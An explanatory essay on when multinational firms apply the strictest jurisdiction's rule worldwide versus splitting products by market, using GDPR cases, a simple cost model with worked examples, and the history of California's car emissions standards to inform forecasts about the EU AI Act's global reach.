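# Whether Multinational Firms Level Up to the Strictest Rule, and What That Predicts for AI

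## What levelling up means

When one large market adopts a much stricter rule than others have, a company that sells in many countries has to decide how widely to apply it. In the spring of 2018, just before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a new privacy law, took effect, Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but not the American one. The legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter makes this comparison in *Cost-Based California Effects* and points out that the GDPR does not generally apply to dealings between an American business and an American customer. The law therefore did not require any of the three companies to change its policy for Americans.

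Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how strict rules spread across borders, and more recently about how often firms act as Google did here and how often as Amazon did. AI has revived the argument. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, one of the first laws written specifically for AI, and its effect on people outside Europe will depend partly on how companies choose to respond.

### What a firm can do

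Frankenreiter illustrates the main options with a toy example. Widget Inc. is the only maker of widgets in two neighbouring countries, and it makes them from a plastic that some people consider a health hazard. One country passes a law that widgets sold there must be steel, which costs more and has no advantage beyond avoiding the possible hazard. The firm can split, selling steel widgets in that country and plastic ones next door. It can level up, which means applying the strictest market's rule in markets whose law does not require it. In this case it would sell steel widgets in both countries, perhaps because running two production lines would cost more than the extra steel. If steel widgets would be unprofitable, the firm can withhold, which means it stops selling in the strict country. The term also covers a firm that only delays a product or feature there.

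Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, present the same options as a decision tree. The firm decides whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to offer one version or two. They add that real firms make both decisions together. A company unwilling to apply a rule worldwide may still stay in the strict market if it can build a separate version cheaply enough.

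A single law usually contains many requirements, and a firm can level up on some while splitting on others. Under the GDPR, for example, a company might run one compliance office for all its data but give only Europeans the right to have their data deleted.

A fourth outcome is quiet non-compliance, in which the firm stays in the strict market and declares that it complies, but does not do what the rule requires. Observers often miss this because no firm announces it, and most public evidence about firms' conduct is what firms write about themselves. Frankenreiter used published privacy policies because companies handle data out of public view. He considers the policies a fair proxy, since a firm that breaks its own policy risks legal trouble in both Europe and the United States.

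A company can also announce that it is levelling up without doing so. In April 2018 Facebook said it would use facial recognition only for users who turned it on. Europeans had to opt in, but for many Americans the feature was on by default, according to a later US government complaint. This was part of the alleged misconduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement in 2019. Anyone who had read only the announcement would have recorded it as levelling up. AI rules could make this problem worse. Siegmann and Anderljung cite two critics of the draft AI Act, Veale and Borgesius, who doubted that authorities could enforce its labelling duty because they would struggle to find unlabelled deepfakes.

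### Four things that share a name

People often call any influence of EU law abroad "the Brussels effect". Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that this use is too loose and separates four meanings: EU law that itself applies to foreigners, foreign legislatures that copy it, companies that adopt it by choice, and international agreements or technical standards that incorporate and spread it. For forecasting, agreements and standards can be grouped with copying, because they reach firms mostly through national law. Lobbying by firms needs a separate category.

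Complying with an extraterritorial rule, one that by its own terms binds foreign firms or conduct abroad, is the easiest behaviour to mistake for levelling up. The GDPR covers business units that operate from within the EU, and businesses elsewhere to the extent that they target people in the EU. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because it applies to providers anywhere if people use their system's output in the EU (Almada 2025, *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*). An American company that complies because it falls under either law is obeying a rule that binds it.

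*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, shows how easily complying with a rule in one market can be mistaken for levelling up. It reports an analysis of almost 3,000 global companies, in which nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, and offers this as a sign that the Act is having a global ripple effect. But a Texas company that sells an AI product in Germany has to comply with the Act there, and has good reason to mention it to investors. The figure would be the same even if all these companies were splitting, that is, following the Act only in the EU.

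When another government copies a strict rule, applying it in that country is no longer the firm's choice. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives Brazil's 2020 data protection law as an example of legislation that the GDPR inspired. A firm that now gives Brazilians GDPR-style rights is following Brazilian law, to the extent that the law requires those rights.

The remaining kind is lobbying, in which a firm that must meet the strict rule in one market presses another government to impose it on everybody. Greenleaf's list has no separate entry for lobbying, which is a little odd because the theory began with it.

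### From Vogel to Bradford

The political scientist David Vogel introduced the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He described how strict rules in one place gave companies that traded across borders a reason to lobby for similar rules in others. In the popular version, which Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu told in 2006, California tightens its emissions rules and General Motors builds every American car to the Californian standard because one design is cheaper than two. Frankenreiter went back to the book and found that Vogel had not claimed this.

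Vogel and Kagan (2002) restate the mechanism in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. A firm that wants to export to a rich, strict market adjusts its exports to the rules there. It would then like its home country to adopt similar rules, because it could make its products for the two markets more alike and gain from the larger scale, and it would have a head start over domestic rivals that had never prepared to export. Environmental groups want the same law for their own reasons, and they and the firm make an effective coalition. (The literature calls such allies "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups who each had a reason to want alcohol sales banned.) Vogel meant this as an answer to the fear of a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken their rules to attract business.

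Unlike the popular version, Vogel's theory predicts that evidence of levelling up will appear in lobbying records and later in statutes. Under his theory, a firm may keep selling the laxer product at home until the law there changes.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford made the firm's own choice central in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and her 2020 book of the same name. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter statement of the theory, separates two stages. In the *de facto* ("in fact") Brussels Effect, companies that have adjusted to an EU rule apply it to their products or conduct worldwide, while other countries' laws stay the same. In the *de jure* ("in law") effect, other governments adopt the rule too, often after those same companies have lobbied for it so that their domestic competitors face the same burden. This second stage is Vogel's mechanism. Bradford adds that it often never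 happens, and often doesn't need to, because much of global business already follows the EU rule.

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* gives another reason why one stage might lead to the next: a multinational that has just standardised its processes will strongly oppose any foreign law that conflicts with them. But Almada expects that firms which find the EU's rules too cumbersome, or which can avoid them with a separate product, may use their influence against the EU's approach.

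Firms can level up for more than one reason, and Frankenreiter distinguishes between them. In cost-based levelling up, a firm applies the strict rule everywhere because a second version would cost more. But a firm may also level up because customers elsewhere will pay for the better product, or because it wants good publicity. The two kinds look identical from outside but are likely to last for different lengths of time, since a firm that levelled up for publicity can reverse course fairly cheaply when the publicity stops mattering.

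### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that a strict rule becomes a global one only under five conditions.

The market has to be large, and it has to account for a large share of the firm's sales. An EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which covers recyclable parts and toxic heavy metals, had little effect on American carmakers, who by Bradford's account sold virtually no cars in Europe. Korean and Japanese carmakers, who sold many there, adjusted. Siegmann and Anderljung split this condition in two. The absolute size of the EU market affects whether a firm stays in it, and its size relative to the firm's other markets affects whether the firm applies the rule abroad.

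The government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish or exclude firms that ignore them. The EU, for example, has a large market but no corporate tax rate to export, because its member states have kept the power to set their own rates.

Firms level up to the EU's rules only if those rules are the strictest, and they aren't always. The United States set stricter rules on corporate governance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, so a company could meet the EU's standard without meeting the American one. Sometimes each of two governments is stricter on a different point, and a firm that cannot separate its markets may end up following a combination tougher than either government required.

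The target of the rule must be unable to move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. If the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could take their business to another financial centre, but consumers will not emigrate to avoid a product safety rule. Later writers have broadened the term. Almada uses it to mean that the rule does not much reduce demand for the product, and Siegmann and Anderljung include supply as well. A forecaster should probably check both the original and the broader senses, because a rule that makes a product much worse can shrink the market under the strict rule even if nobody leaves it.

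Last, the product or conduct has to be hard to divide between markets. Bradford argues that chemicals often are, because making them separately for each market gives up economies of scale. DVDs were easy to divide because region codes let film distributors set different release dates, prices and content for different parts of the world, so distributors had no reason to apply one region's rules everywhere.

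This fifth condition matters most to whether firms level up. Bradford is explicit that the other four only secure compliance within the strict jurisdiction's own reach, which quick applications of the theory tend to miss. A huge market with a capable regulator and a severe rule will get its rule obeyed at home, but a firm that splits its operations by market can comply there without following the rule elsewhere.

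Some of Bradford's own examples of indivisibility are not levelling up in the sense used here. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after the American authorities had cleared it. This ended the deal everywhere, and the firms had no choice in the matter, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Bradford also cites the EU's emissions trading scheme. As she described it in 2014, an airline flying from San Francisco to London needed permits for the entire flight's emissions, though only nine percent of those emissions occurred in EU airspace. The rule itself covered the whole journey. An airline would have been levelling up if it had bought EU permits for a flight from San Francisco to Tokyo.

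Indivisibility can also be temporary. Bradford wrote that Google had to adjust its global operations because it had technical difficulty isolating its European data, but allowed that new technology might remove such obstacles. By 2022 Frankenreiter judged that online services could generally tell where their customers were and treat them differently based on location.

### Rules on products and rules on production

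Vogel accepted that his effect might be largely limited to rules on products, which cover what a thing contains or gives off in use, and might not extend much to rules on production, which cover how it is made. Fritz Scharpf, whom Vogel and Kagan quote, used steel as an example. Steel from a furnace that pours out sulphur dioxide is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, so a foreign producer who cleaned up the furnace would not have a better product to sell.

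Jonathan Golub found the same divide inside the EU. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark could keep out goods that failed their strict product standards, and the EU often responded by raising the common standard towards theirs. These countries had no similar power over how factories elsewhere in the EU operated, and common rules on production often ended up close to what the least strict members would accept.

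One exception is the EU's ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, which regulated how the trapper worked rather than the pelt. Sebastiaan Princen found that the EU still pushed Canada, and to a lesser degree the United States, towards stricter rules. The change was fairly cheap for them, and the EU could use access to its market as leverage. So whether a rule covers a product or its production matters less than whether the strict market can and will shut out goods because of how they were made.

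Much AI regulation governs how a system is produced. A user cannot tell from a chatbot's answer whether the developer kept proper records or assessed the system's risks. But the EU makes such duties a condition of sale for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so these duties resemble the fur example more than the steel one.

### What a forecast has to name

Almost any outcome could be made to fit the statement "Facebook will level up to the GDPR." Aَ forecast that could be proved wrong is "On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR begins to apply, Facebook will leave facial recognition off by default for users in the United States, as it does for users in the EU," because it specifies a rule, a firm, a feature, another market and a date. By the US government's account, this forecast would have been wrong, although Facebook had issued a worldwide privacy policy.

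A forecast has to name the specific service as well as the firm. WhatsApp already belonged to Facebook in 2018, when it put a new privacy policy on its German site but left its American policy unchanged until 2020. The forecast also has to name the feature, because companies level up piecemeal. The other market should be one where no law already demands the same thing, and the forecast needs a date because the law there can change. A company that let Californians see the data it held on them in 2018, because Europeans had that right, was levelling up. By 2020 California's own privacy act was in force, so a company doing the same thing was obeying state law.

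## How a firm chooses between one version, two versions and leaving

A firm that faces a strict rule in one market can estimate what it would earn by levelling up, splitting or withholding, and pick the most profitable. An outsider seldom has the firm's figures but can often tell that one cost is far larger than another, which may be enough for a forecast. The calculation uses seven quantities, all for the same period, such as a year:

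- S is the firm's profit in the strict market after it has paid to comply there.
- W is its profit everywhere else from the unchanged product.
- N is the number of units it sells everywhere else.
- c is the extra cost, or lost revenue, on each of those units if the firm sells the compliant version instead.
- b is the extra amount that buyers elsewhere would pay per unit for the compliant version.
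- F is the cost of building and keeping a second version.
- R is the expected cost of treating customers differently, through lawsuits, bad publicity or a later law elsewhere that makes the firm redo the work. A one-in-twenty chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit adds $10 million to R.

The firm's total profit is then:

- Level up: S + W − N(c − b)
- Split: S + W − F − R
- Withhold: W

S and W are the same whether the firm levels up or splits, so they don't affect that choice. Levelling up beats splitting when giving everyone the compliant version costs less than running two versions, which is when N(c − b) is less than F + R. Withholding is best when S is less than both N(c − b) and F + R, because the firm then earns too little in the strict market to cover the cost of either way of staying in it.

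The size of the EU's market mainly explains why firms stay in it. People often cite that size as a reason to expect levelling up, but S drops out of the choice between one version and two.

A firm that stays has to design a compliant version whatever it does elsewhere. As Siegmann and Anderljung point out, it has already paid that cost when it considers levelling up, so c includes only costs that grow with sales elsewhere. Extending a software change to one more user costs almost nothing, but a rule on removing harmful posts may require more staff as the number of users rises. According to a 2021 report, between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderated content for Facebook.

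The calculation also assumes that the compliant version is legal everywhere. If another country forbids what the strict market requires, one version cannot serve both, and the firm has to make two versions or leave one of the markets.

### Three worked examples

The figures below are invented for illustration and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | S | W | N(c − b) | F + R | Level up | Split | Withhold |
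|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer part in a device | 200 | 500 | 5 | 21 | 695 | 679 | 500 |
| Limit on profitable data use | 300 | 2,000 | 350 | 50 | 1,950 | 2,250 | 2,000 |
| Costly rule in a small market | 3 | 400 | 20 | 5 | 383 | 398 | 400 |

In the first case, a company sells ten million phone chargers a year outside the strict market. The strict market requires a heat-resistant part that adds 50 cents to the cost of each charger. Buyers elsewhere don't care about the part, so levelling up costs $5 million. A second production line with its own stock and safety tests would cost $20 million, and the company puts R at $1 million, so it levels up. If the part added $3 per charger instead of 50 cents, levelling up would cost $30 million and the company would split.

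The second company runs a free online service with 100 million users outside the strict market. The new rule bans a use of personal data that brings in $4 per user a year. Users elsewhere would use the service slightly more if the company stopped, which is worth 50 cents each, so levelling up costs $3.50 per user, or $350 million. Sorting users by location costs $30 million and R is $20 million, so the company splits. If it couldn't split, it would leave the strict market, because levelling up would cost more than the $300 million it earns there. Encompass' *Ignore the nay sayers Brussels will continue to rule the tech world* argues more generally that digital firms may confine compliance to Europe when a rule makes their service worse.

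Suppose instead that the service is a dating site whose users badly want their data kept private, and that b, the extra business the stricter version brings in, is worth $3.60 a year per user to the company. Levelling up now costs only 40 cents a user, or $40 million, and is cheaper than splitting.

In the third case, the strict market is a small country where the firm would earn only $3 million after complying. The firm sells 20 million units elsewhere, and the compliant version costs $1 more per unit. Making a second version would cost $5 million, and selling two versions would add no further risk. Both ways of staying lose money, so the firm withholds the product. If the market were bigger and S were $8 million, the firm would stay and sell two versions.

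A forecast that firms will withhold products from a small market should allow for the chance that its government will foresee this and give way first. Britain launched its own conformity mark for goods, the UKCA mark, but has had to keep accepting the EU's CE mark for most products. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* attributes this largely to the many firms that had no interest in a separate assessment.

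A firm that only delays its launch by a year gives up one year of S, which may be worthwhile if it expects the rule to become clearer or compliance to become cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some developers to launch AI products elsewhere first and take on the EU's compliance costs later.

### Early and late forks

F depends heavily on the fork, the point in design or production where the two versions split. Siegmann and Anderljung apply this to the stages of building an AI system. A developer chooses a design, gathers data, trains a model, often adjusts it for a particular use (fine-tuning), tests it, and gives customers an interface. A rule requiring more representative training data could force an early fork, and the developer would then have to gather new data, train a second model and keep both up to date. The developer would also lose economies of scale, since each model would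 have fewer users to spread its costs over and to learn from. A rule that a chatbot must tell people it is a machine allows a late fork, because the developer can add a line of text to the interface only in countries that require it.

A firm can also split a physical product into two versions after it is sold, if the regulated feature is software. After the rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla sent its European cars a software update that restricted Autopilot and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

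Sometimes a firm can choose the stage at which it splits a product into two versions. If fine-tuning is enough to satisfy a rule against biased output, a developer can keep one base model and fine-tune a copy for the strict market, which is much cheaper than training a second model. A forecaster therefore needs to know the cheapest method the regulator will accept.

Firms are more likely to level up when separate versions would have to diverge early in development, but they may still not do so if the compliant version suits other markets badly. The draft AI Act required the data used to develop a high-risk system to reflect the place where people would use it. Siegmann and Anderljung note that if regulators took this to mean training only on European data, firms might be reluctant to sell the resulting system elsewhere.

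F also includes smaller costs. The firm has to work out which customers get which version, for example from their internet addresses. This costs more if there is a heavy penalty for mistaking a European for an American, though Siegmann and Anderljung expected regulators to accept a good-faith effort. The firm may also need a second set of tests and documents.

A firm that already sells different versions has paid much of F, so the next strict rule is more likely to make it split. Some governments force firms to pay part of F by requiring them to store residents' data locally, which means keeping that data separate. Encompass complains that EU data protection authorities have become so strict about sending Europeans' data abroad that firms increasingly have to handle it separately.

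Firms can also settle on something in between. *The “New” Economics of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, McCalman and Staiger, 2020) models firms that sell in two countries with different tastes. A firm may offer a different version in each, but its fixed costs rise at an increasing rate as the versions grow further apart. The firm therefore does best by making each version somewhat closer to the other than local buyers would like. By the same logic, when a strict law fixes one version, a firm may move the other part of the way towards the law's requirements, keeping the components that are cheap to share and dropping the expensive ones.

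### Why a large foreign market favours splitting

The cost of a second version may hardly depend on how much the firm sells elsewhere, but the extra cost of levelling up, N(c − b), grows with every sale there. Splitting becomes cheaper than levelling up once the firm sells more than (F + R)/(c − b) units elsewhere. For the charger company, that is $21 million divided by 50 cents, or 42 million chargers. It levels up because it sells only ten million elsewhere. A rival with the same costs that sold 60 million would spend $30 million on levelling up, so it would do better to split.

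Frankenreiter draws two predictions from this. If firms level up to save money, smaller firms should do it more often than large ones. Among firms of similar size, those that earn a larger share of their revenue in the strict market should level up more often, because following the strict rule everywhere adds costs to fewer of their sales elsewhere.

Both predictions assume that other things are equal, which they often aren't. If splitting a production run raises the cost of each unit in the strict market too, F grows with sales there, and a big strict market then directly favours levelling up. R is probably larger for larger firms, because journalists and regulators watch them most closely. If large firms level up more often than small ones, as Frankenreiter found among American websites after the GDPR, R or b is a likelier explanation than the cost of a second version.

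Competitors also affect c. When every large firm in an industry levels up, customers have no laxer version to switch to, so each firm loses less revenue. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other big technology companies applied worldwide, can be understood as this kind of coordination.

### Motives other than cost

If buyers elsewhere want the stricter version enough that b exceeds c, levelling up is profitable even when a second version would cost nothing. The firm's wait for a foreign law is then a little puzzling, and Frankenreiter offers several explanations. Buyers may have had no way to tell which products were safer until a foreign regulator started checking. (The CE mark works as a sign of quality in Australia and New Zealand, according to Siegmann and Anderljung.) The law may have drawn attention to a danger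 that people elsewhere had not thought about. Or the design cost may have been the obstacle. If a safer design costs $10 million and would bring in only $6 million from buyers elsewhere, the firm won't develop it unprompted. Once a law has made the firm spend the $10 million, selling the safer design elsewhere adds $6 million in profit.

A firm may also fear for its reputation, since customers can resent foreigners getting something better. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the criticism of Nestlé for applying laxer standards in some developing countries, and think AI companies are especially exposed because the press is keen to criticise them. The timing of a change can hint at this motive. Frankenreiter, writing in ProMarket, points out that Facebook announced its worldwide privacy changes during the scandal over the use of its users' data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

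A firm that thinks other countries will soon copy the strict rule may prefer to change everything at once rather than build a second version and later scrap it. A firm may also follow the strict rule everywhere in the hope that other countries then won't copy it into law. Frankenreiter suggests that the largest online services may have extended European-style privacy promises to Americans to persuade regulators that the United States didn't need a new law.

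The last motive comes from inside the firm. Engineers may object to building a version they consider unsafe, and managers may have told staff for years that the company has one standard. Siegmann and Anderljung see staff protests at large American technology companies, such as those over military work, as a sign that employees can make a double standard embarrassing. Outsiders will find this motive hard to quantify, so it is probably best to treat it as a modest addition to R unless staff have already protested about the issue.

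### How long levelling up lasts and who gains

A firm that levels up to avoid the cost of a second version is likely to stop once a redesign, or better tools for telling customers apart, makes that version cheap. Where a second version is already cheap, a firm can stop levelling up within months. In April 2018, Airbnb told users in its American privacy policy that they could ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Frankenreiter reads the change as Airbnb reserving the right to refuse deletion to people the GDPR did not protect.

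A second, tougher law can have the same effect by raising c. A firm that willingly gave everyone the first set of protections may decide that the next set is too expensive to extend to everyone. And a firm that levelled up to head off a law at home no longer has that reason to do so once the threat of the law has passed.

A firm's motive for levelling up also affects who gains. In Frankenreiter's widget example, buyers in the strict country benefit if the firm levels up, because a single production line keeps down the price of their steel widgets. Buyers in the neighbouring country may pay more for steel they don't want. When a firm levels up because of demand, buyers elsewhere gain on the whole, and the firm can still sell plastic widgets to anyone who prefers them.

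Frankenreiter argues that whether it is bad for a country to have another country's rule imposed on it in this way depends on how well its own lawmaking works. If its voters weighed up the rule and preferred cheaper products, cost-based levelling up overrides them. The rule they get instead is the strictest one any large market has adopted, which is likely to differ noticeably from what a typical voter wants. Levelling up also leaves fewer places to try a different rule and compare results. But businesses often have more influence over lawmakers than consumers do, and then the law may be laxer than the public would like. Bradford defends the Brussels Effect in the United States partly for this reason, but accepts that many consumers in developing countries would balance safety and price differently from Europeans.

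In the model of Grossman and colleagues, firms left to themselves choose the designs that are best for the world as a whole if each product affects only its buyer. When a product also affects other people, firms make their versions for different countries too much alike. For example, a car can endanger other drivers. Buyers tend to ignore that harm, so they don't penalise a firm enough for selling a car poorly suited to local conditions.

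Foreigners can also gain from a strict rule without any firm levelling up. *International Spillovers of Quality Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models standards that add to firms' fixed costs. In the model, these standards benefit countries that never adopted them by drawing in higher-quality firms and improving those countries' terms of trade.

A firm may apply the strictest rule everywhere even if the rule is a bad one, because keeping two versions costs the same whether a law protects privacy or restricts speech. Frankenreiter warns in ProMarket that the mechanism that might lead Google to give Americans better privacy could also lead companies to censor what people say.

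## The record on emissions rules for cars and factories

Carmakers sold separate California cars for long periods between the 1970s and the 2010s, so the popular story that General Motors built all its American cars to California's standard is mostly wrong. When carmakers moved towards one car for the whole country, it was usually because federal law had caught up with California's or because they wanted to stop other states from copying California's rules.

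### Two standards and no more

California limited exhaust emissions from new cars starting with the 1966 model year, two years before the federal government did. Carmakers feared a different rule in every state, and in 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars. It exempted California, which had unusually bad smog and had begun regulating first. California needs a waiver from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for its standards, but the agency can refuse only on narrow grounds, according to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*.

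In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards if they copied the standards exactly. In 1990 it also barred these states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the Californian and the federal one.

A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of American limits, no matter how many states copy California, which holds down the cost of selling different versions in different states. Each state that copies California also leaves fewer cars under the laxer rule, which makes levelling up cheaper. By 2019, California and the states that followed it made up about a third of the American car market, according to & the West, a Stanford University publication.

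### Separate cars for California

| Model years | California's rules against federal ones | What carmakers sold in other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | California required a crankcase valve; no federal rule | Cars with the valve |
| 1975–81 | California's limits generally tighter | Separate "49-state" cars |
| 1994–98 | New low-emission programme in California; weaker federal limits | Mostly cars built to the federal limits |
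| 1999–2003 | Federal law still weaker | Low-emission cars, under a voluntary agreement |
| 2004–16 | Two strict standards, fairly close together | Separate cars in some cases, shared designs in others |
| 2017–25 | Matching limits on smog-forming pollutants | One car |

The first pollution control on American cars does fit the popular story of levelling up. It was a simple part, a hose and a valve that reduced the escape of unburned gases from the engine. Carmakers put it on new cars in California in 1961 and throughout the country in 1963, as Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004) recount in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*. Congress did not authorise federal emissions limits until 1965, so no federal limit required the nationwide change.

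Exhaust limits required more expensive equipment, and carmakers built separate versions of their cars for California and the other 49 states. In the 1975 model year, a new car could emit 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile under the federal limit but only 0.9 grams in California. Chen and colleagues studied how the industry met the new standards of 1975 and 1979–81, but they covered only the "49-state version" of each car because they lacked comparable data on the Californian ones.

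By the mid-1980s it was no longer clear whether California's standards or the federal ones were stricter. In 1985 California allowed 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, against a federal limit of 1.0, but it allowed 7 grams of carbon monoxide, against a federal limit of 3.4. A single car designed for both markets would have had to meet the lower limit for each pollutant, a tougher combination than either government required. Congress had made this mix of limits possible in 1977, when it began to compare California's standards with the federal ones as a package, recognising that a tighter limit on one pollutant might require a looser limit on another.

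### A bargain to avoid a patchwork

In 1990 California adopted a much stricter programme, starting with 1994 models. It limited the average emissions of each company's fleet, so a company could sell some dirtier cars if it sold enough clean ones. It also required zero-emission cars, which at the time meant battery-electric ones, to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' Californian output in 1998 and 10 percent in 2003. Thirteen north-eastern states pledged in 1991 to copy the low-emission standards.

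The carmakers made a counter-offer in the autumn of 1993. They would sell low-emission cars in the 49 states outside California, years before federal law could require it, if the north-eastern states gave up California's programme, particularly its electric-car mandate. Negotiating a deal took more than four years, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Sales began in the north-east in 1999 and in the rest of the country in 2001. New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the mandate and California's limits on heavier vehicles.

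The agreement counts as levelling up, because no law required low-emission cars in a state such as Texas. But the cost of building two versions hadn't been enough to persuade the carmakers to do this. They had to meet California's limits from 1994 but didn't extend low-emission cars to the whole country until 2001, after other states had threatened to impose California's entire programme. The National Research Council concluded that the carmakers would have had no incentive to agree without California's technology and the other states' right to copy its rules.

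The council also took the deal as proof that two standards put a substantial burden on manufacturers. The deal is weaker evidence of that than it first appears, because the carmakers were offering to meet the low-emission requirement everywhere in order to limit the reach of the electric-car mandate, which would have cost them far more per car. In 1996 California's regulator estimated that a low-emission petrol car cost $120 more to produce than one that met the federal limits. Its estimate of the extra cost of an electric car rose from $1,350 in 1990 to about $20,000 in 2000.

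Even at $120 a car, levelling up would have cost a company $120 million a year for every million cars it sold outside California, and the industry estimated in 1994 that the cost would be higher, at $788 a car. Carmakers were also unlikely to recover the difference from buyers. One company told the council that it had to charge the same price for two cars that looked identical apart from their emissions equipment, although another said that buyers accept higher prices where the rules are stricter.

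### Electric cars for the states that required them

In 1996 California repealed its electric-car mandate for the years 1998 to 2002, before it had taken effect. In exchange, seven carmakers promised to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on Californian roads and to support the national low-emission programme. The California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* records the first leases of General Motors' EV1 in 1996 and Honda's EV Plus in 1997. General Motors spent an estimated $1 billion developing zero-emission cars, and by 2006 the National Research Council judged that electric cars had failed to find a wide market.

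Later electric cars of this kind, which companies offered mainly to satisfy a mandate in the states that had one, became known as "compliance cars". In the United States, for example, Fiat sold its first 500e only in California and Oregon. Sergio Marchionne, then head of Fiat Chrysler, said in 2014 that the company lost $14,000 on each one and that he hoped people wouldn't buy it.

A compliance car is an extreme case of splitting. Developing a second version is expensive, but selling it everywhere would cost much more, because the company loses money on every sale. The rules sometimes made splitting easier. From 2003, California counted fuel-cell cars in any state that had copied its mandate towards its own requirement, and cars in California counted towards the other states' requirements, so a carmaker could meet several states' rules with one small group of cars.

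### How one car became normal

In 2004 California and the federal government both introduced new limits, and the gap between them shrank. EPA estimated that by 2020 California's limits would cut hydrocarbons from vehicles in the north-east by only about 1 percent more than the federal limits. An association of north-eastern air regulators estimated the extra benefit at 15 percent and later revised its figure to between 5 and 8 percent, depending on the state.

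A Honda representative told the National Research Council in 2005 that the company designed its vehicles to meet both the California and federal standards when possible, because dealers near state borders often swap cars. The law firm Foley is therefore too sweeping when it says that carmakers in this period had no choice but to make separate cars for California. Honda's approach fits the popular story that firms level up to save costs, but the two standards were already close by then, and the council heard this from only one company.

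EPA issued its "Tier 3" standards in 2014, and they closed most of the remaining gap between federal and California rules when they took effect with the 2017 models. They use the same emission limits as California's categories, according to the technical reference site DieselNet, and the California Air Resources Board said that EPA had modelled them on California's rules. EPA said they would let carmakers sell the same vehicles in all 50 states. General Motors praised the agency for creating one set of standards nationwide, according to Mobility Engineering's *EPA Finalizes Tier 3 Program for Lower Vehicle Emissions and Low-Sulfur Gasoline*.

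In 2019, & the West wrote that California's rules had become the de facto national standard and that carmakers did not design for different standards. Federal law had largely brought about that result. For greenhouse gases, California had even accommodated the federal rules, agreeing in 2012 to treat a car that met the federal standard as meeting its own.

Certification records could help date these changes more exactly, because they show the standards that a manufacturer has certified each group of engines to meet. They don't show whether the cars comply on the road. In 2015 California's regulator discovered that Volkswagen had used software and other "defeat devices" to evade the limits in many diesel models that were certified as compliant.

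### The 2019 agreements and the end of the waivers

In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to weaken the federal greenhouse gas standards, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to cut the average emissions of the new cars they sold nationwide by 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 model year. Volvo joined later. The federal rule that followed in 2020 required cuts of only 1.5 percent a year. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court over California's right to set its own standards.

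The five companies were levelling up under contract, but only part of the way, since California's original plan called for cuts of 4.7 percent a year. They gained some protection in case a later president or court restored the tougher rule, and the other carmakers bet that this would not happen. All of these firms made cars for the same two markets under the same laws, so a forecast that "carmakers will level up" would have been right about only some of them.

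EPA restored California's waiver in 2022, and in 2024 it approved another for a rule that would have required all new cars sold in the state to be electric or plug-in hybrid by 2035. Congress revoked the second waiver in 2025. The California Air Resources Board made the 2035 rule optional and issued emergency regulations. By November 2025, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' trade group, manufacturers could certify cars to either California's 2012 standards or its newer ones.

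The contracts still bound six carmakers after the waiver was revoked, according to CarPro's *Six Automakers Still Bound by California Emission Laws*. The sixth, Fiat Chrysler's successor Stellantis, signed in 2024 and also accepted targets for electric-car sales that run to the 2030 model year. CarPro cites analysts who expect the contracts to cost the companies little, because they can comply largely by selling more of the hybrids and other efficient models they already make.

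The original five's agreements end with the 2026 model year. If the companies keep cutting emissions at the same pace after that, the reason will be demand, plans they have already paid for or an expectation that the rules will return. Their 2026 sales are poor evidence of voluntary levelling up, because the agreements still covered that year's models.

### A Japanese subsidy and American cars

Most of this history shows when companies changed their cars, but their reasons are open to dispute. *Global Policy Spillovers*, a University of Chicago working paper by Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of one country's policy on cars sold in another. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers of new cars about $700 to $1,500 if the car beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Carmakers did not have to meet the target, but qualifying cars were effectively 5 to 10 percent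 cheaper.

Japanese carmakers sell some models in both Japan and the United States and others only in the United States. If they carried over improvements made for Japan, the American versions of the shared models should have become more efficient relative to the US-only models. Ito and colleagues compared 94 shared models with 42 US-only models over the model years 2003 to 2019. The two groups had followed similar trends before the subsidy. Afterwards, the fuel economy of the shared models rose by an extra 8.65 percent in the United States, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 14 percent.

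In Japan itself, the subsidy improved the fuel economy of these cars by an estimated 25.2 percent. The carmakers therefore carried roughly a third of the improvement over to the United States. This resembles the compromise between versions in Grossman and colleagues' model.

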